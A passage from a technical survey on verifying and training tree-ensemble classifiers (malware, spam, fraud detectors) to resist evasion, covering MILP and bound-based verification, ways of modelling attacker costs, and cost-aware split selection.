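A logical formula with m clauses can be turned into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Variable i is true when feature i is above 0.5. Each tree outputs −m on the one path where its clause is false, and +1 everywhere else. The ensemble adds these outputs, so its score is m if all clauses are true and at most (m − 1) − m = −1 if any clause is false. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. This means that finding any input with the other label can be hard, even if it doesn't have to be the cheapest one.

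The difficulty can also depend on how the attacker's changes are limited. For boosted trees with one split each, Zhang and colleagues list an exact polynomial-time method, but *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) notes that the hardness result largely extends to one-split trees. If each feature has its own allowed range (a box constraint), the attacker can choose the worst value for each feature separately, because no tree uses two features. If the limit is on total cost, the attacker must choose which changes to make, which is a version of the NP-hard knapsack problem. For these ensembles, checking a box constraint is therefore easier than finding the smallest total cost.

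The MILP grows in proportion to the model, but solving time can grow much faster. For L-infinity distance, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.013 seconds per input for a small breast cancer model, 27.5 seconds for a web spam model and 52 minutes for a model of particle physics data. Robust training increased the last two times to 129 seconds and 73 minutes. For a boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. They set a one-hour limit and reported the best evasion found, which may overstate that model's robustness.

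More recently, Chandra and colleagues used a MILP inspired by this one to search for glitches. It handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, with hundreds of features, within about 1.5 hours. These times are only a rough guide because they are for a different problem, a search over the whole input space. Run times like these are acceptable for auditing a finished model but too long for a step that training repeats for every sample.

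### Upper and lower bounds

The cost of any known evasion is an upper bound on the minimum cost, and it can disprove a claim of robustness. Proving robustness requires a lower bound, which is a cost below which no evasion exists.

| Method | Answer | Costs that depend on direction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | Exact minimum | Yes, as separate weights | Exponential in the worst case |
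| Clique bounds | Lower bound | Yes, as separate ranges | Short if only small groups of trees merge, exponential if all do |
| Leaf-tuple search | Upper bound | Yes, with a different distance formula | About one prediction by the whole model per step |
| Large-spread check | Exact, for restricted ensembles | Not in the published form | Almost proportional to model size |

A method that works with L1 distance from one input can often handle weighted costs if the evaluator rescales each feature by the cost of moving it from its current value. In the example, the three thresholds then lie at −0.8, +0.3 and −0.2 from the sample, and the weighted cost is the L1 distance on the new scale. The trees keep their structure because the order of the thresholds does not change. The evaluator has to repeat the rescaling for every sample.

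### Lower bounds from overlapping boxes

To verify a single tree, a program visits each leaf, calculates the distance from the input to the box of inputs that reach that leaf, and keeps the nearest leaf with the wrong label. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) show in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that this takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

An ensemble can be represented as a graph whose points are the leaves that the attacker can reach within the allowed range. A line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. Given K leaves, one from each tree, if every pair of boxes overlaps, all K boxes share a common region. The reachable combinations are therefore exactly the K-cliques, which are sets of K leaves in which every leaf is connected to every other. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same correspondence between cliques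 and possible outputs.

Listing all the K-cliques gives an exact answer. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, this takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. It is practical with a few trees or a few features, but not with many trees and the 2,568 features of EMBER2024.

The quickest lower bound on the ensemble's output for a malicious sample is the sum of each tree's lowest reachable output. If the sum is still positive, the sample is robust. If it is negative, the sample may still be robust, because the sum may combine leaves that no single input can reach.

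Suppose the example detector has a fourth tree, which outputs −1.5 if feature 1 is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The attacker can move feature 1 by up to 0.25 in either direction and cannot change the other features. The lowest reachable outputs add up to −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −1.3, so this bound does not prove robustness. But trees 1 and 4 cannot both give their lowest outputs, because feature 1 would have to be below 0.5 and at least 0.8 at the same time. Merging the two trees leaves three possible combinations, with total outputs of −1.0, +1.0 and −0.5. The lowest total for the whole detector is now −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, which proves that the sample is robust.

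Chen, Zhang and colleagues merge small groups of trees in this way, then merge the groups, and so on. Each level can tighten the bound but may add many more combinations. The program can stop at any level and still return a valid bound, and merging everything would give the exact answer. It finds a distance by binary search, repeating the check with different limits.

The method works for any box of allowed changes, including one with different limits for raising and lowering each feature. The program discards the leaves outside the box. The method does not directly handle a limit on total cost, because the changes within that limit do not form a box. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 extension to other distances, including L1, which should give lower bounds on weighted costs after the change of scale described above.

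A simpler alternative is to drop the whole-number requirement from the MILP, which also gives a lower bound. On the web spam model, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that this bound was only about a quarter of the true distance and took 39.7 seconds to compute, while the exact solution took 47.2 seconds. Their clique bound was 66% of the true distance and took 0.4 seconds.

### Upper bounds from changing one leaf at a time

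Zhang and colleagues' leaf-tuple search starts with an input that already evades the detector and moves it closer to the original. It represents the current evasion as a list of leaves, one per tree. At each step, it considers lists that differ from the current one in a single leaf, discards those that no input can reach or that do not evade the detector, and moves to the one nearest the original input. It stops when no such change shortens the distance.

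The search only needs to examine trees with a threshold at the edge of the current position, since changing the leaf of any other tree cannot bring the input closer. On a model with 400 trees and 784 features, the search considered about 368 alternatives per step and stopped after about 159 steps. Updating the score for one changed leaf is fast, so a step takes about as long as one ordinary prediction. Black-box attacks that use only labels usually need hundreds of predictions per step.

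The search can stop too early. Suppose that in the three-tree example it has flipped trees 2 and 3, for an L1 distance of 0.4. Undoing either flip would get the sample classified as malicious again, and flipping tree 1 as well would increase the distance to 0.6. Flipping trees 1 and 3 instead would require a distance of only 0.3, but the search stops at 0.4 because it would have to change two trees at once to reach that solution.

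Zhang and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. When the search stops, no combination of leaves from the closer neighbouring lists gives a better evasion, whether or not those lists themselves evade. In the example, none of the closer neighbours flips tree 1, so the guarantee does not cover the better evasion. To reduce the risk of a poor result, they start from 20 random evasions and apply random changes when the search gets stuck.

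Across nine ordinary boosted models, the average L-infinity distance the search found was 1.00 to 2.15 times the true minimum. On the particle physics model, the search matched the minimum to the reported precision and took 0.036 seconds instead of 52 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues tested many of the same models as Chen, Zhang and colleagues, so the table combines their web spam results. It gives the average L-infinity distance and time per input, and the MILP times come from Zhang and colleagues.

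| Method | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clique lower bound | 0.0005 (0.40 s) | 0.011 (0.35 s) |
| MILP | 0.0008 (27.5 s) | 0.015 (129 s) |
| Leaf-tuple upper bound | 0.001 (0.05 s) | 0.017 (0.03 s) |

Together, the two fast methods take less than half a second per input and narrow the average distance to within a factor of two. They would show, even without the MILP, that robust training increased this average roughly 11-fold or more. This comparison needs white-box access, which defenders have to their own models. The ratios are approximate because the averages come from different numbers of test inputs.

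### Ensembles built for verification

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hard problem by restricting the ensemble during training. They observe that trees are difficult to check jointly when their thresholds on the same feature are close together.

Suppose a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree errs if the value falls to 10, and another errs if it rises above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both at once, although checking each tree separately would suggest that he can. If the thresholds were more than 4 apart, he could never reach both from the same starting value.

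They call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's limit. Successful attacks on different trees then change different features, so the attacker can combine them without interference. For an ensemble of m trees that decides by majority vote, with m odd, the check has three steps:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote wrongly.
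2. Sort these changes by size.
3. Combine the (m + 1)/2 smallest and compare the result with k.

For L1 distance, combining means adding, and for L-infinity it means taking the largest. In the three-tree example, each feature appears in only one tree, so the thresholds cannot conflict. If the trees voted, the check would sort the changes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and add the two smallest to get 0.3, the exact L1 minimum. The running time is of order N + m log m, where N is the total number of nodes.

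Ordinary forests do not meet the condition. In Calzavara and colleagues' experiments, any two trees in a standard random forest violated it because the same important features and thresholds appeared throughout the forest. Their algorithm therefore trains more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. When this fails, which is more likely for large ensembles, the researchers divide the features into groups and train part of the ensemble on each group.

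Verification is much faster for large-spread forests. In one experiment, forests of 101 trees of depth 6 were trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and tested on about 4,200 images. SILVA, an existing verifier, could not determine whether an ordinary forest was robust on 166 of the images, even with ten minutes for each. The check for the large-spread forest gave an answer for every image in 129 seconds in total.

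Accuracy can fall a lot on security data. The table gives the accuracy of forests of the same size and their robust accuracy under the largest L-infinity limit tested on each dataset.

| Dataset (limit k) | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: robust | Large-spread: accuracy | Large-spread: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (0.015) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Web spam (0.0006) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

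On web spam, the restriction lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and raised robust accuracy by one. On the malware data, it raised robust accuracy by ten points, but an ordinary forest with only 25 trees of depth 4 achieved half of that gain, with the same accuracy as the restricted model (0.88) and a robust accuracy of 0.83. Calzavara and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable, but they do not report false positive rates, which a malware team would need before accepting such a model.

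The published check assumes one limit for all features and both directions. The argument would also work for a box constraint, with limits l_j and h_j for lowering and raising feature j, if thresholds on that feature in different trees were more than l_j + h_j apart. A feature that attackers can easily change would have large limits and need widely spaced thresholds, which would probably make it less useful to the classifier. Calzavara and colleagues did not test this version.

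The approach is also restricted to majority voting. The leaves of boosted trees have different values, so the cheapest flips may lower the score too little, and sorting no longer finds the best combination. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the approach to boosted models, such as those trained with LightGBM. It treats the choice of flips as an optimisation problem and gives efficient ways to solve it in practical cases. Its experiments also confirmed that verifying ordinary tree ensembles does not scale to large models.

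## How are an attacker's costs written down?

The calculations in the previous section took the cost of each change as given. In practice, a defender has to estimate these costs and write them in a form that a training algorithm or a solver can use. Researchers have tried several forms, from a single cost per feature to a graph of every change an attacker can make. More expressive forms are usually harder to compute with.

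### One price per feature

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, model the cost as a weighted sum:

a(x′) = Σ_j a_j · |x′_j − x_j|,

where x is the input the attacker would most like to use, x′ is the altered version, and a_j is the cost of changing feature j by one unit. For a spammer, x is the email with the best sales pitch. Removing the product's name would hurt the pitch more than removing most other words, so it gets a higher weight. If every weight is 1, the cost is the L1 distance.

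Against a linear classifier, the lowest-cost evasion changes only one feature. Suppose a spam filter adds 3 points per unit of feature 1 and 2 points per unit of feature 2, and the spammer has to lower the score by 4. If each unit of change costs 6 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, he can lower feature 1 by 1.33 units at a cost of 8, or feature 2 by 2 units at a cost of 2. Changing both would cost more than changing feature 2 alone, because feature 2 lowers the score more per unit of cost. In a tree ensemble, changing a feature further stops helping once it has crossed its last useful threshold. No single change evades the three-tree detector in the previous section, so its attacker has to compare combinations of changes.

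Lowd and Meek also studied attackers who see only labels. Against a linear classifier with continuous features, such an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This guarantee does not hold for arbitrary logical rules. For example, if a classifier passes only two inputs and the attacker knows the higher-cost one, the attacker can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. A decision tree can represent this classifier, so the guarantee does not extend to trees in general.

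The formula assigns the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it. The adaptive attack cost in the previous section has a separate weight for each direction, and the MILP can minimise this cost too. A total cost is harder to use in training, because whether an attacker can push a training point across one threshold depends on how much of his budget he has already used on other features.

### A range for each feature

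In their work on Twitter spam, Chen and colleagues train with ranges instead of costs. They scale every feature to run from 0 to 1. Their cost-driven constraint then gives, for each value of each feature, the range an attacker can move it to. In one illustration, a feature is harder to change near the ends of its scale than in the middle, and an attacker who starts at 0.7 can reach any value from 0.45 to 0.90.

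A box constraint has one limit for lowering each feature and one for raising it:

C(x_j) = [x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j].

If l_j and h_j equal ε for every feature, the box is an L-infinity bound. If raising a feature is free and lowering it is impossible, the range becomes [x_j, 1], the case that monotone classifiers address. A training algorithm can apply the constraint to a point with one comparison. A point below a threshold η can cross it if x_j + h_j ≥ η, and a point at or above η can cross it if x_j − l_j < η.

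The range can also depend on the sample. Chen and colleagues give an example of such a conditioned constraint:

- Benign samples cannot change.
- Malicious samples with a score above 0.9 can move anywhere in [x_j, 1].
- Other malicious samples can move by 10% of their value in either direction.

Suppose the algorithm is considering a threshold of 0.5. A malicious sample with a score of 0.9 or less can cross it if its value is between about 0.455 and 0.556. A malicious sample with a higher score can cross it from any value below 0.5.

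The plain box also lets the imagined attacker move benign training points, and the condition on class corrects this. The 10% rule has a different flaw. A feature with the value 0 can never change, so the imagined attacker could not add a first certificate to an unsigned malware file. The extra computation is small, since the algorithm only needs each point's class and current score. The example is only an illustration, and Chen and colleagues used boxes in their experiments.

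### Costs for 25 Twitter features

The Twitter study uses about 423,000 labeled tweets with links, of which 186,526 are spam. A spam link typically sends the reader through a chain of redirects to a landing page with the harmful content. Of the 25 features, 21 describe these chains and the servers behind them, and four describe the user's account and posts.

Chen and colleagues rank the cost of changing a feature by five factors:

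- **Economic:** Some changes require spending, for example on domains or servers.
- **Functionality:** A website that secretly mines cryptocurrency needs its hashing function, so removing the function ends the attack.
- **Suspiciousness:** An account that sends more tweets than 99% of users is easy to notice.
- **Monotonicity:** One direction may be easier than the other. Malware authors can add unused libraries to a program more easily than they can remove libraries it needs.
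- **Attack seed:** Changes may cost more or less if the attacker starts from a benign sample and adds malicious content to it.

Each direction of change in a feature is assigned to one of four cost categories, which are relative to one another and have no fixed prices. The table groups the 25 features by their two categories, one for each direction.

| Cost to lower | Cost to raise | Features | Examples |
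|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negligible | 2 | Distance covered by the redirect chain; domains per landing-page IP address |
| Medium | Negligible | 5 | Countries in the chain; continents in the chain |
| Low | Negligible | 13 | Length of the chain; domains in the chain |
| Low | High | 1 | IP addresses per landing page |
| Negligible | Low | 3 | Hashtags; mentions of other users |
| Negligible | Medium | 1 | Tweets by the account |

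All but one of the features have a direction in which change costs almost nothing.

The distance feature adds up the kilometres between the servers in a redirect chain. Spammers use compromised machines and rented servers all over the world, while benign chains usually stay within one or two countries. To imitate a benign chain, a spammer would have to pay more for servers that are close together.

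The other two high-cost changes are spreading the landing pages' domains over more IP addresses and giving each page more addresses. Both require more servers, often "bulletproof" ones whose operators tolerate illegal content. A spammer could avoid the expense by running fewer landing pages or using cheap servers, but fewer pages earn less and hosting companies take down pages on cheap servers more often.

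Raising the tweet count is a medium-cost change because simple filters can catch unusually active accounts. Adding hashtags or mentions is less conspicuous, partly because tweet length limits how many fit.

### From categories to limits and weights

Each category gets a limit, written α for negligible, β for low, γ for medium and μ for high cost. A higher-cost change should have a smaller limit, so μ < γ < β < α. The limits are fractions of a feature's scale, and the defender has to choose them by trial.

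The evaluation reverses this mapping. If the box lets a low-cost feature move twice as far as a medium-cost one, then moving it by one unit should cost half as much. With the weight for negligible cost set to 1, each category k gets

w_k = α / (limit of category k).

Chen and colleagues trained 19 models in four families. Within a family, the boxes vary in size but their limits keep the same proportions, so one set of weights fits the whole family. The table gives the smallest box in each family.

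| Family | Limits: negligible, low, medium, high | Weights: negligible, low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 1, 2, 4, ∞ |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 1, 1, 2, ∞ |
| 4 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.03, 0 | 1, 2, 2, ∞ |

The limits in the second family would give low-cost changes a weight of 1.5, but the published weight is 2. These changes therefore cost the simulated attacker a third too much, which can make the models in that family look more robust than they are.

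An infinite weight means that the simulated attacker never makes the change. In three of the four families, he can't shorten the redirect distance or buy more landing-page servers. If a real spammer does either, neither the training nor the evaluation will have covered it. The largest gain in the Twitter study, a 10.6-fold increase in adaptive attack cost over ordinary training, comes from the first of these families, so it depends on the assumption that spammers do neither.

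The weights are also not measured in money. Moving one negligible-cost feature across its whole scale costs 1, and the model does not relate that 1 to a spammer's budget.

### What a box leaves out

A box limits how far each feature can move but not the attacker's total cost. In the smallest box of the first family, moving any feature to its limit costs 0.08, since 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 × 2 = 0.02 × 4. Each of the 25 features can move in at least one direction, so moving them all to their limits costs up to 25 × 0.08 = 2.00. The box allows this attack but excludes moving a single negligible-cost feature by 0.10, which would cost 0.10, or one twentieth as much. Treant, a training method that a later section describes, limits the total cost by giving the attacker a budget and a set of rules that each have a cost.

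A box also treats features as independent. If a spammer moves all his redirect servers to one country, the distance, the number of countries and the number of continents all fall together. A box lets an attacker change each of them alone, which makes the attacker too powerful, so training may guard against an impossible chain with servers on four continents but in only two countries. A sum of weighted changes counts the spammer's single move three times, which can overstate the cost of evasion. Extra constraints in the MILP can exclude impossible combinations, but they do not correct the triple counting.

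### Graphs of priced transformations

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych et al., 2018) represents the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is an input the attacker can produce, and each directed edge is a transformation with a cost. The cost of an altered input is the sum of the edge costs along the lowest-cost path from the original.

The graph can handle both of the box's problems. Adding the costs along a path gives the attacker's total cost. A single edge can change several features at once, so "move the servers to one country" can be one transformation with one cost. The graph leaves out impossible inputs.

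The graph is hard to search because it can be very large. If each of 25 features can take 20 values, it can have 20²⁵, or about 3 × 10³², nodes. A search program can generate nodes as it reaches them, so it doesn't need to store them all. Uniform-cost search expands the lowest-cost unexpanded node it has found, so the first evasion it selects for expansion has the lowest possible cost. A* search also uses an estimate of the remaining cost to choose the next node. It still finds a lowest-cost evasion if the estimate is never too high.

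For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary provides such an estimate. In a test on Twitter bots, A* with this estimate expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search. Multiplying the estimate by 5 cut the run time by a factor of about 1,000, while still guaranteeing a cost of at most five times the minimum. For trees, a lower bound like the clique bound in the previous section could provide the estimate, but Kulynych and colleagues did not test this, and calculating a bound at every search node could be slow.

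They tested whether boosted trees make the same mistakes as a linear model. They found the fewest changes that would get an account past a logistic regression, then tried the changed accounts on a boosted model. The boosted model also misclassified 74% of the accounts that barely crossed the regression's boundary. The share rose to 95% for accounts changed enough that the regression classified them as human with at least 75% confidence.

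Another experiment measured the attacker's cost in dollars instead of the number of changes. Online services charged about $2 to write a tweet or reply and about $0.025 for a like or retweet. The attacker could raise but not lower four features that depend on these services. The target was again the logistic regression, which was 88% accurate.

| Goal | Bots with a possible evasion | Minimum cost: lowest | Average | Highest |
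|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as human | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| Human with at least 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The test included only 41 bots, so the second row describes about eight accounts. The prices are also lower bounds, and they may be far too low for two features, the average numbers of likes and retweets per tweet. To raise its average by one like, an account with 100 tweets needs 100 more likes, which cost $2.50. The calculation, as Kulynych and colleagues describe it, multiplies the change in the average by the price of a single like, which gives $0.025. Writing more tweets would also lower both averages. A graph can represent such dependence between features if its designer includes it, but each edge in this graph changes only one feature.

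### Budgets in money and the value of an attack

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, criticise work on robust trees for limiting each feature separately and ignoring the total cost. They give the attacker a budget in dollars for the sum of all changes. They also consider what he earns. If g(x′) is the gain from a successful attack and c(x, x′) is its cost, then its utility is

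u = g(x′) − c(x, x′),

and the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the changes do not affect the gain, this is the same as requiring c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so each sample has its own budget. A thief who needs a new $20 card to evade a fraud detector would not buy one for a $15 purchase but would for a $2,000 purchase. A fixed budget of $30 treats the two purchases alike.

The cost of changing a feature need not be proportional to the size of the change. One example concerns loan applicants who improve a credit score by paying to share the credit of someone with a perfect score of 1. Each payment, priced at $10,000, moves the applicant's score halfway to 1, so going from x to x′ costs

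10,000 · log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)).

Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that real credit agencies may work differently. The MILP could handle this cost exactly.

They tested a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on three datasets.

| Dataset | Size | What the attacker can change | Gain |
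|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 3,400 accounts | Tweets and replies ($2), likes and retweets ($0.025) | Number of followers |
| Payment fraud | 600,000 transactions | Device type ($0.10), email domain ($0.20), card type ($20) | Transaction amount |
| Home loans | 300,000 applicants | 28 of 33 features ($0.10 to $10,000) | Loan amount |

The attack is greedy: at each step, it makes the change that most raises the wrong class's score per dollar. On the fraud data, its median cost equalled the true minimum and its average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum.

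On the fraud data, a $10 budget was enough to evade the three models in 45% of cases on average. A new card costs more than $10, so these evasions changed only the device or the email domain and cost at most $0.30. The average profit against TabNet was about $125 per successful attack.

On the Twitter data, a $1,000 budget was enough in 80% of cases, but only 22% of attacks broke even or made a profit. The budget alone would make the detector seem much easier to exploit than it is. However, the 22% depends on an arbitrary exchange rate, because the gain is set to the number of followers, which values each follower at $1.

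Kireev and colleagues also trained TabNet on altered examples. Training against a fixed budget worked when the attacker stayed within that budget, but was less reliable against attackers who sought profit. On the loan data, it hardly helped, and one model trained for a $4,000 budget let the attacker earn more than an undefended model did. Training with a separate budget for each sample worked better against profit-seeking attackers and gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget.

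This training method uses gradients, so it does not work for trees. An evaluator can still apply the idea to a tree ensemble by using the MILP to compute each sample's minimum cost and comparing that cost with g(x) − τ. A conditioned constraint could give valuable samples wider ranges during training, but neither Kireev and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried this.

The study also measured how much accuracy is lost by leaving out every feature the attacker can change, which does work as a defence for trees. On the Twitter data, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence could improve little. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the fraud data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data, where random guessing would score 50%.

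### Choosing a model and keeping its costs current

The table compares the five models by what they can represent and what they require when the classifier is a tree ensemble.

| Cost model | Total spending | Direction of change | Dependent features | Computation for trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted linear cost | Yes | With two weights per feature | Only through added constraints | One MILP per sample |
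| Box constraint | No | Yes | No | One comparison per training point and threshold |
| Conditioned constraint | No | Yes | No | As for a box, plus the class and score of each point |
| Transformation graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | A search that can grow exponentially |
| Money budget with gain | Yes | Yes | Not in the published tests | Thousands of predictions per greedy attack |

Checking a box constraint takes little enough computation to repeat at every threshold during training. An evaluation can use a more detailed cost model, and it should not just reuse the costs from training. If an expert has put a feature in the wrong category, weights based on the same categories contain the same error, and the adaptive attack cost does not reveal it.

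Such mistakes are likely because the categories depend on judgement. In their general guidance, Chen and colleagues rate adding IP addresses as medium cost and adding domain names as low cost, but in their Twitter table they rate adding either to a redirect chain as negligible cost. They also rate sending fewer tweets as negligible, although a spammer who does so may reach fewer people.

Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender can use estimates instead of exact costs, as long as the estimates are no higher than the real costs. A robustness guarantee then covers everything a real attacker can afford, though training with low estimates may reduce accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a box whose limits are at least as wide as the real ones.

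A safe estimate can also become unsafe over time. The $2 price for a tweet dates from 2018, and the 2022 study used it again. It applies to a tweet written by a person, and a spammer with a text generator would pay far less. Chen and colleagues based their ratings for hashtags and mentions partly on Twitter's limit of 140 characters, which the company had doubled in 2017. When a cost changes, an evaluator can put the new weight into the MILP and recompute the minimum for the existing model, but changing the limits in a box constraint requires retraining the model.

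## How does cost-aware training choose a split?

Cost-aware training builds trees greedily, one node at a time, as ordinary training does, but it calculates the gain differently. For each candidate split, the algorithm finds the training points that an attacker could move across the threshold within a set budget, places them where they most reduce the split's quality, and then computes the gain.

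### The best split after the attacker has moved

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* wrote this as a max-min problem in 2019, for attackers with an L-infinity bound. Chen and colleagues replaced the bound with a cost-driven constraint. A candidate split on feature j at threshold η divides the points I at a node into three groups:

- L, the points that stay below η whatever the attacker does
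- R, the points that stay at or above η whatever the attacker does
- ΔI, the uncertain set, whose points the attacker can put on either side

Let s be a score that is higher when the classes are more mixed, such as the Gini impurity. If A is the part of the uncertain set that ends up on the left, training looks for

(j*, η*) = argmax over j, η of min over A ⊆ ΔI of [ s(I) − s(L ∪ A, R ∪ (ΔI \ A)) ].

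The bracket is the ordinary gain after the attack. The attacker picks A to minimise this gain, and the algorithm picks the split with the largest minimum gain. Since s(I) doesn't depend on A, the attacker only has to maximise the score after the split.

A split compares a single feature with a threshold, so changes to other features have no effect on it. With a box constraint, the uncertain set is therefore every point whose value of feature j lies in the window

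[η − h_j, η + l_j),

where h_j and l_j are the box's limits for raising and lowering the feature. If raising is cheap and lowering is expensive, the window extends far below the threshold and only a little above it.

### An example with eight files

Suppose eight files reach a node. On one feature, the malicious files have the values 0.10, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35, and the benign files have the values 0.45, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Attackers alter only the malicious files, and they can raise the feature by up to 0.20 or lower it by up to 0.05. The Gini impurity before the split is 0.5.

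A threshold at 0.40 separates the classes perfectly, for a gain of 0.5, but the malicious files at 0.22, 0.28 and 0.35 can all rise past it. If k of them do, the left side still contains only malicious files, while the right side contains four benign and k malicious ones. The weighted impurity is then k / (4 + k). It is highest when all three files cross, at 0.429, so the worst-case gain is 0.071.

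A threshold at 0.575 puts the benign file at 0.45 on the malicious side, for a gain of 0.3. No malicious file can get above 0.55, so the uncertain set is empty and the worst-case gain is also 0.3. Ordinary training would choose 0.40, but cost-aware training would choose 0.575.

Suppose the algorithm instead used a uniform bound that let every file move by 0.20 in either direction. The benign files at 0.45 and 0.70 could then both cross the threshold at 0.575. If both were on the left, the gain would drop to 0.167.

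| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Files that can cross | Gini gain | XGBoost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | None | 0 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 0.40 | Malicious files only, up 0.20 or down 0.05 | 3 | 0.071 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | All files, 0.20 either way | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.575 | None | 0 | 0.300 | 1.14 |
| 0.575 | Malicious files only, up 0.20 or down 0.05 | 0 | 0.300 | 1.14 |
| 0.575 | All files, 0.20 either way | 2 | 0.167 | 0.53 |

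The last column is XGBoost's gain for the first tree, with λ = 1 and γ = 0 as in the earlier six-file example.

The uniform bound underestimates the gain from splitting at 0.575. That threshold would still be the best one on this feature, because every other midpoint between neighbouring values has a worst-case gain of 0 under the bound. But if a split on another feature had a worst-case gain of 0.2, training would instead choose that split, and the tree would lose one with a gain of 0.3 against the real attacker.

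Correcting either the direction or the class would be enough here. If only malicious files can move, none of them reaches 0.575. If all files can move but can fall by only 0.05, the benign file at 0.70 cannot fall to 0.575. The attacker's best option is then to leave the file at 0.45 on the left, and the gain is 0.3 again.

### Why there are so many assignments

Each point in the uncertain set can end up on the left or the right, so a set of size |ΔI| has 2^|ΔI| possible assignments. Three uncertain points have 8 possible assignments, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. The algorithm would have to search these assignments for every threshold of every feature at every node. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* describes the search at a single threshold as an integer program with one yes-or-no variable per uncertain point, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general.

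With the Gini impurity, the problem is easier than the number of assignments suggests, because the impurity depends only on how many points of each class are on each side. If the uncertain set has u₀ benign and u₁ malicious points, these counts have only (u₀ + 1)(u₁ + 1) possible combinations. For 50 uncertain points, half benign and half malicious, that is 676 combinations.

Boosted trees don't have this advantage. After the first tree, each training point has its own derivatives g and h, which depend on how well the earlier trees predict it. Malicious points are no longer interchangeable, so every assignment can give a different gain.

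### The 2019 shortcuts

For classical decision trees, which choose splits by information gain or Gini impurity, *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* uses the share of each class that lies on the left. Let N₀ and N₁ be the numbers of benign and malicious points at the node, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers that end up on the left. If n₀/N₀ equals n₁/N₁, the split does nothing to separate the classes and the gain is 0. The attacker should therefore bring the two shares as close together as possible. For each number of benign points that could be on the left, the algorithm

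1. calculates the number of malicious points that would make the shares equal,
2. rounds this number up and down and limits it to what the uncertain set allows,
3. keeps the combination with the smallest gap found so far.

At the threshold of 0.40, all the malicious files and none of the benign ones start on the left. The attacker in the example can reduce the malicious share on the left to 1/4, which leaves a gap of 0.25. Under the uniform bound, the attacker can also move the benign file at 0.45 to the left. Both shares are then 1/4, so the gain in the table is 0.

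The smallest gap does not always give the smallest gain. If δ is the gap, N the number of points at the node, and n_L and n_R the numbers on the two sides, the Gini gain works out as

Gain = 2 · N₀² · N₁² · δ² / (N² · n_L · n_R).

When two assignments have the same gap, the one whose sides are more nearly equal has the lower gain. The 2019 method does not account for this.

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, solve the Gini case with a formula. If only malicious points move, the number of uncertain points that the attacker should leave on the left is

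x = N₁ · L₀ / N₀ − L₁,

where L₀ and L₁ are the numbers of benign and malicious points in L. Because the impurity is a concave function of this number, the worst case is one of the two whole numbers next to x, or the end of the allowed range if x lies outside it. At 0.40, x is 4 · 0/4 − 1 = −1, so the attacker leaves none of the three uncertain files on the left.

For boosted trees, the 2019 work tries only four assignments and keeps the lowest gain:

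- every point stays where it is
- all uncertain points go to the right
- all uncertain points go to the left
- every uncertain point switches sides

The heuristic can miss the worst case by a wide margin. Suppose two benign files are certain to stay on the left and two on the right, while four malicious files lie just below the threshold and can cross it. All four assignments put the malicious files together on one side, and XGBoost's gain is 0.53 for the first tree in each case. If an attacker moved two of the malicious files across, each side would have two benign and two malicious files, and the gain would be 0. The heuristic would still rate this split about as highly as it rates the threshold at 0.575 under the uniform bound.

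### The greedy algorithm

Chen and colleagues place the uncertain points one at a time. At each node, their algorithm does the following:

1. Sort the points by one feature and take the midpoints between neighbours as candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, use the cost-driven constraint to find the uncertain set.
3. Put the points that cannot cross on their own sides.
4. Take the first uncertain point, compute the score with it on the left and with it on the right, and leave it on the side with the higher score. In a tie, it goes to the right.
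5. Repeat step 4 for the other uncertain points, keeping the earlier placements.
6. Subtract the final score from s(I) to get the gain.
7. After going through all features and thresholds, return the split with the highest gain.

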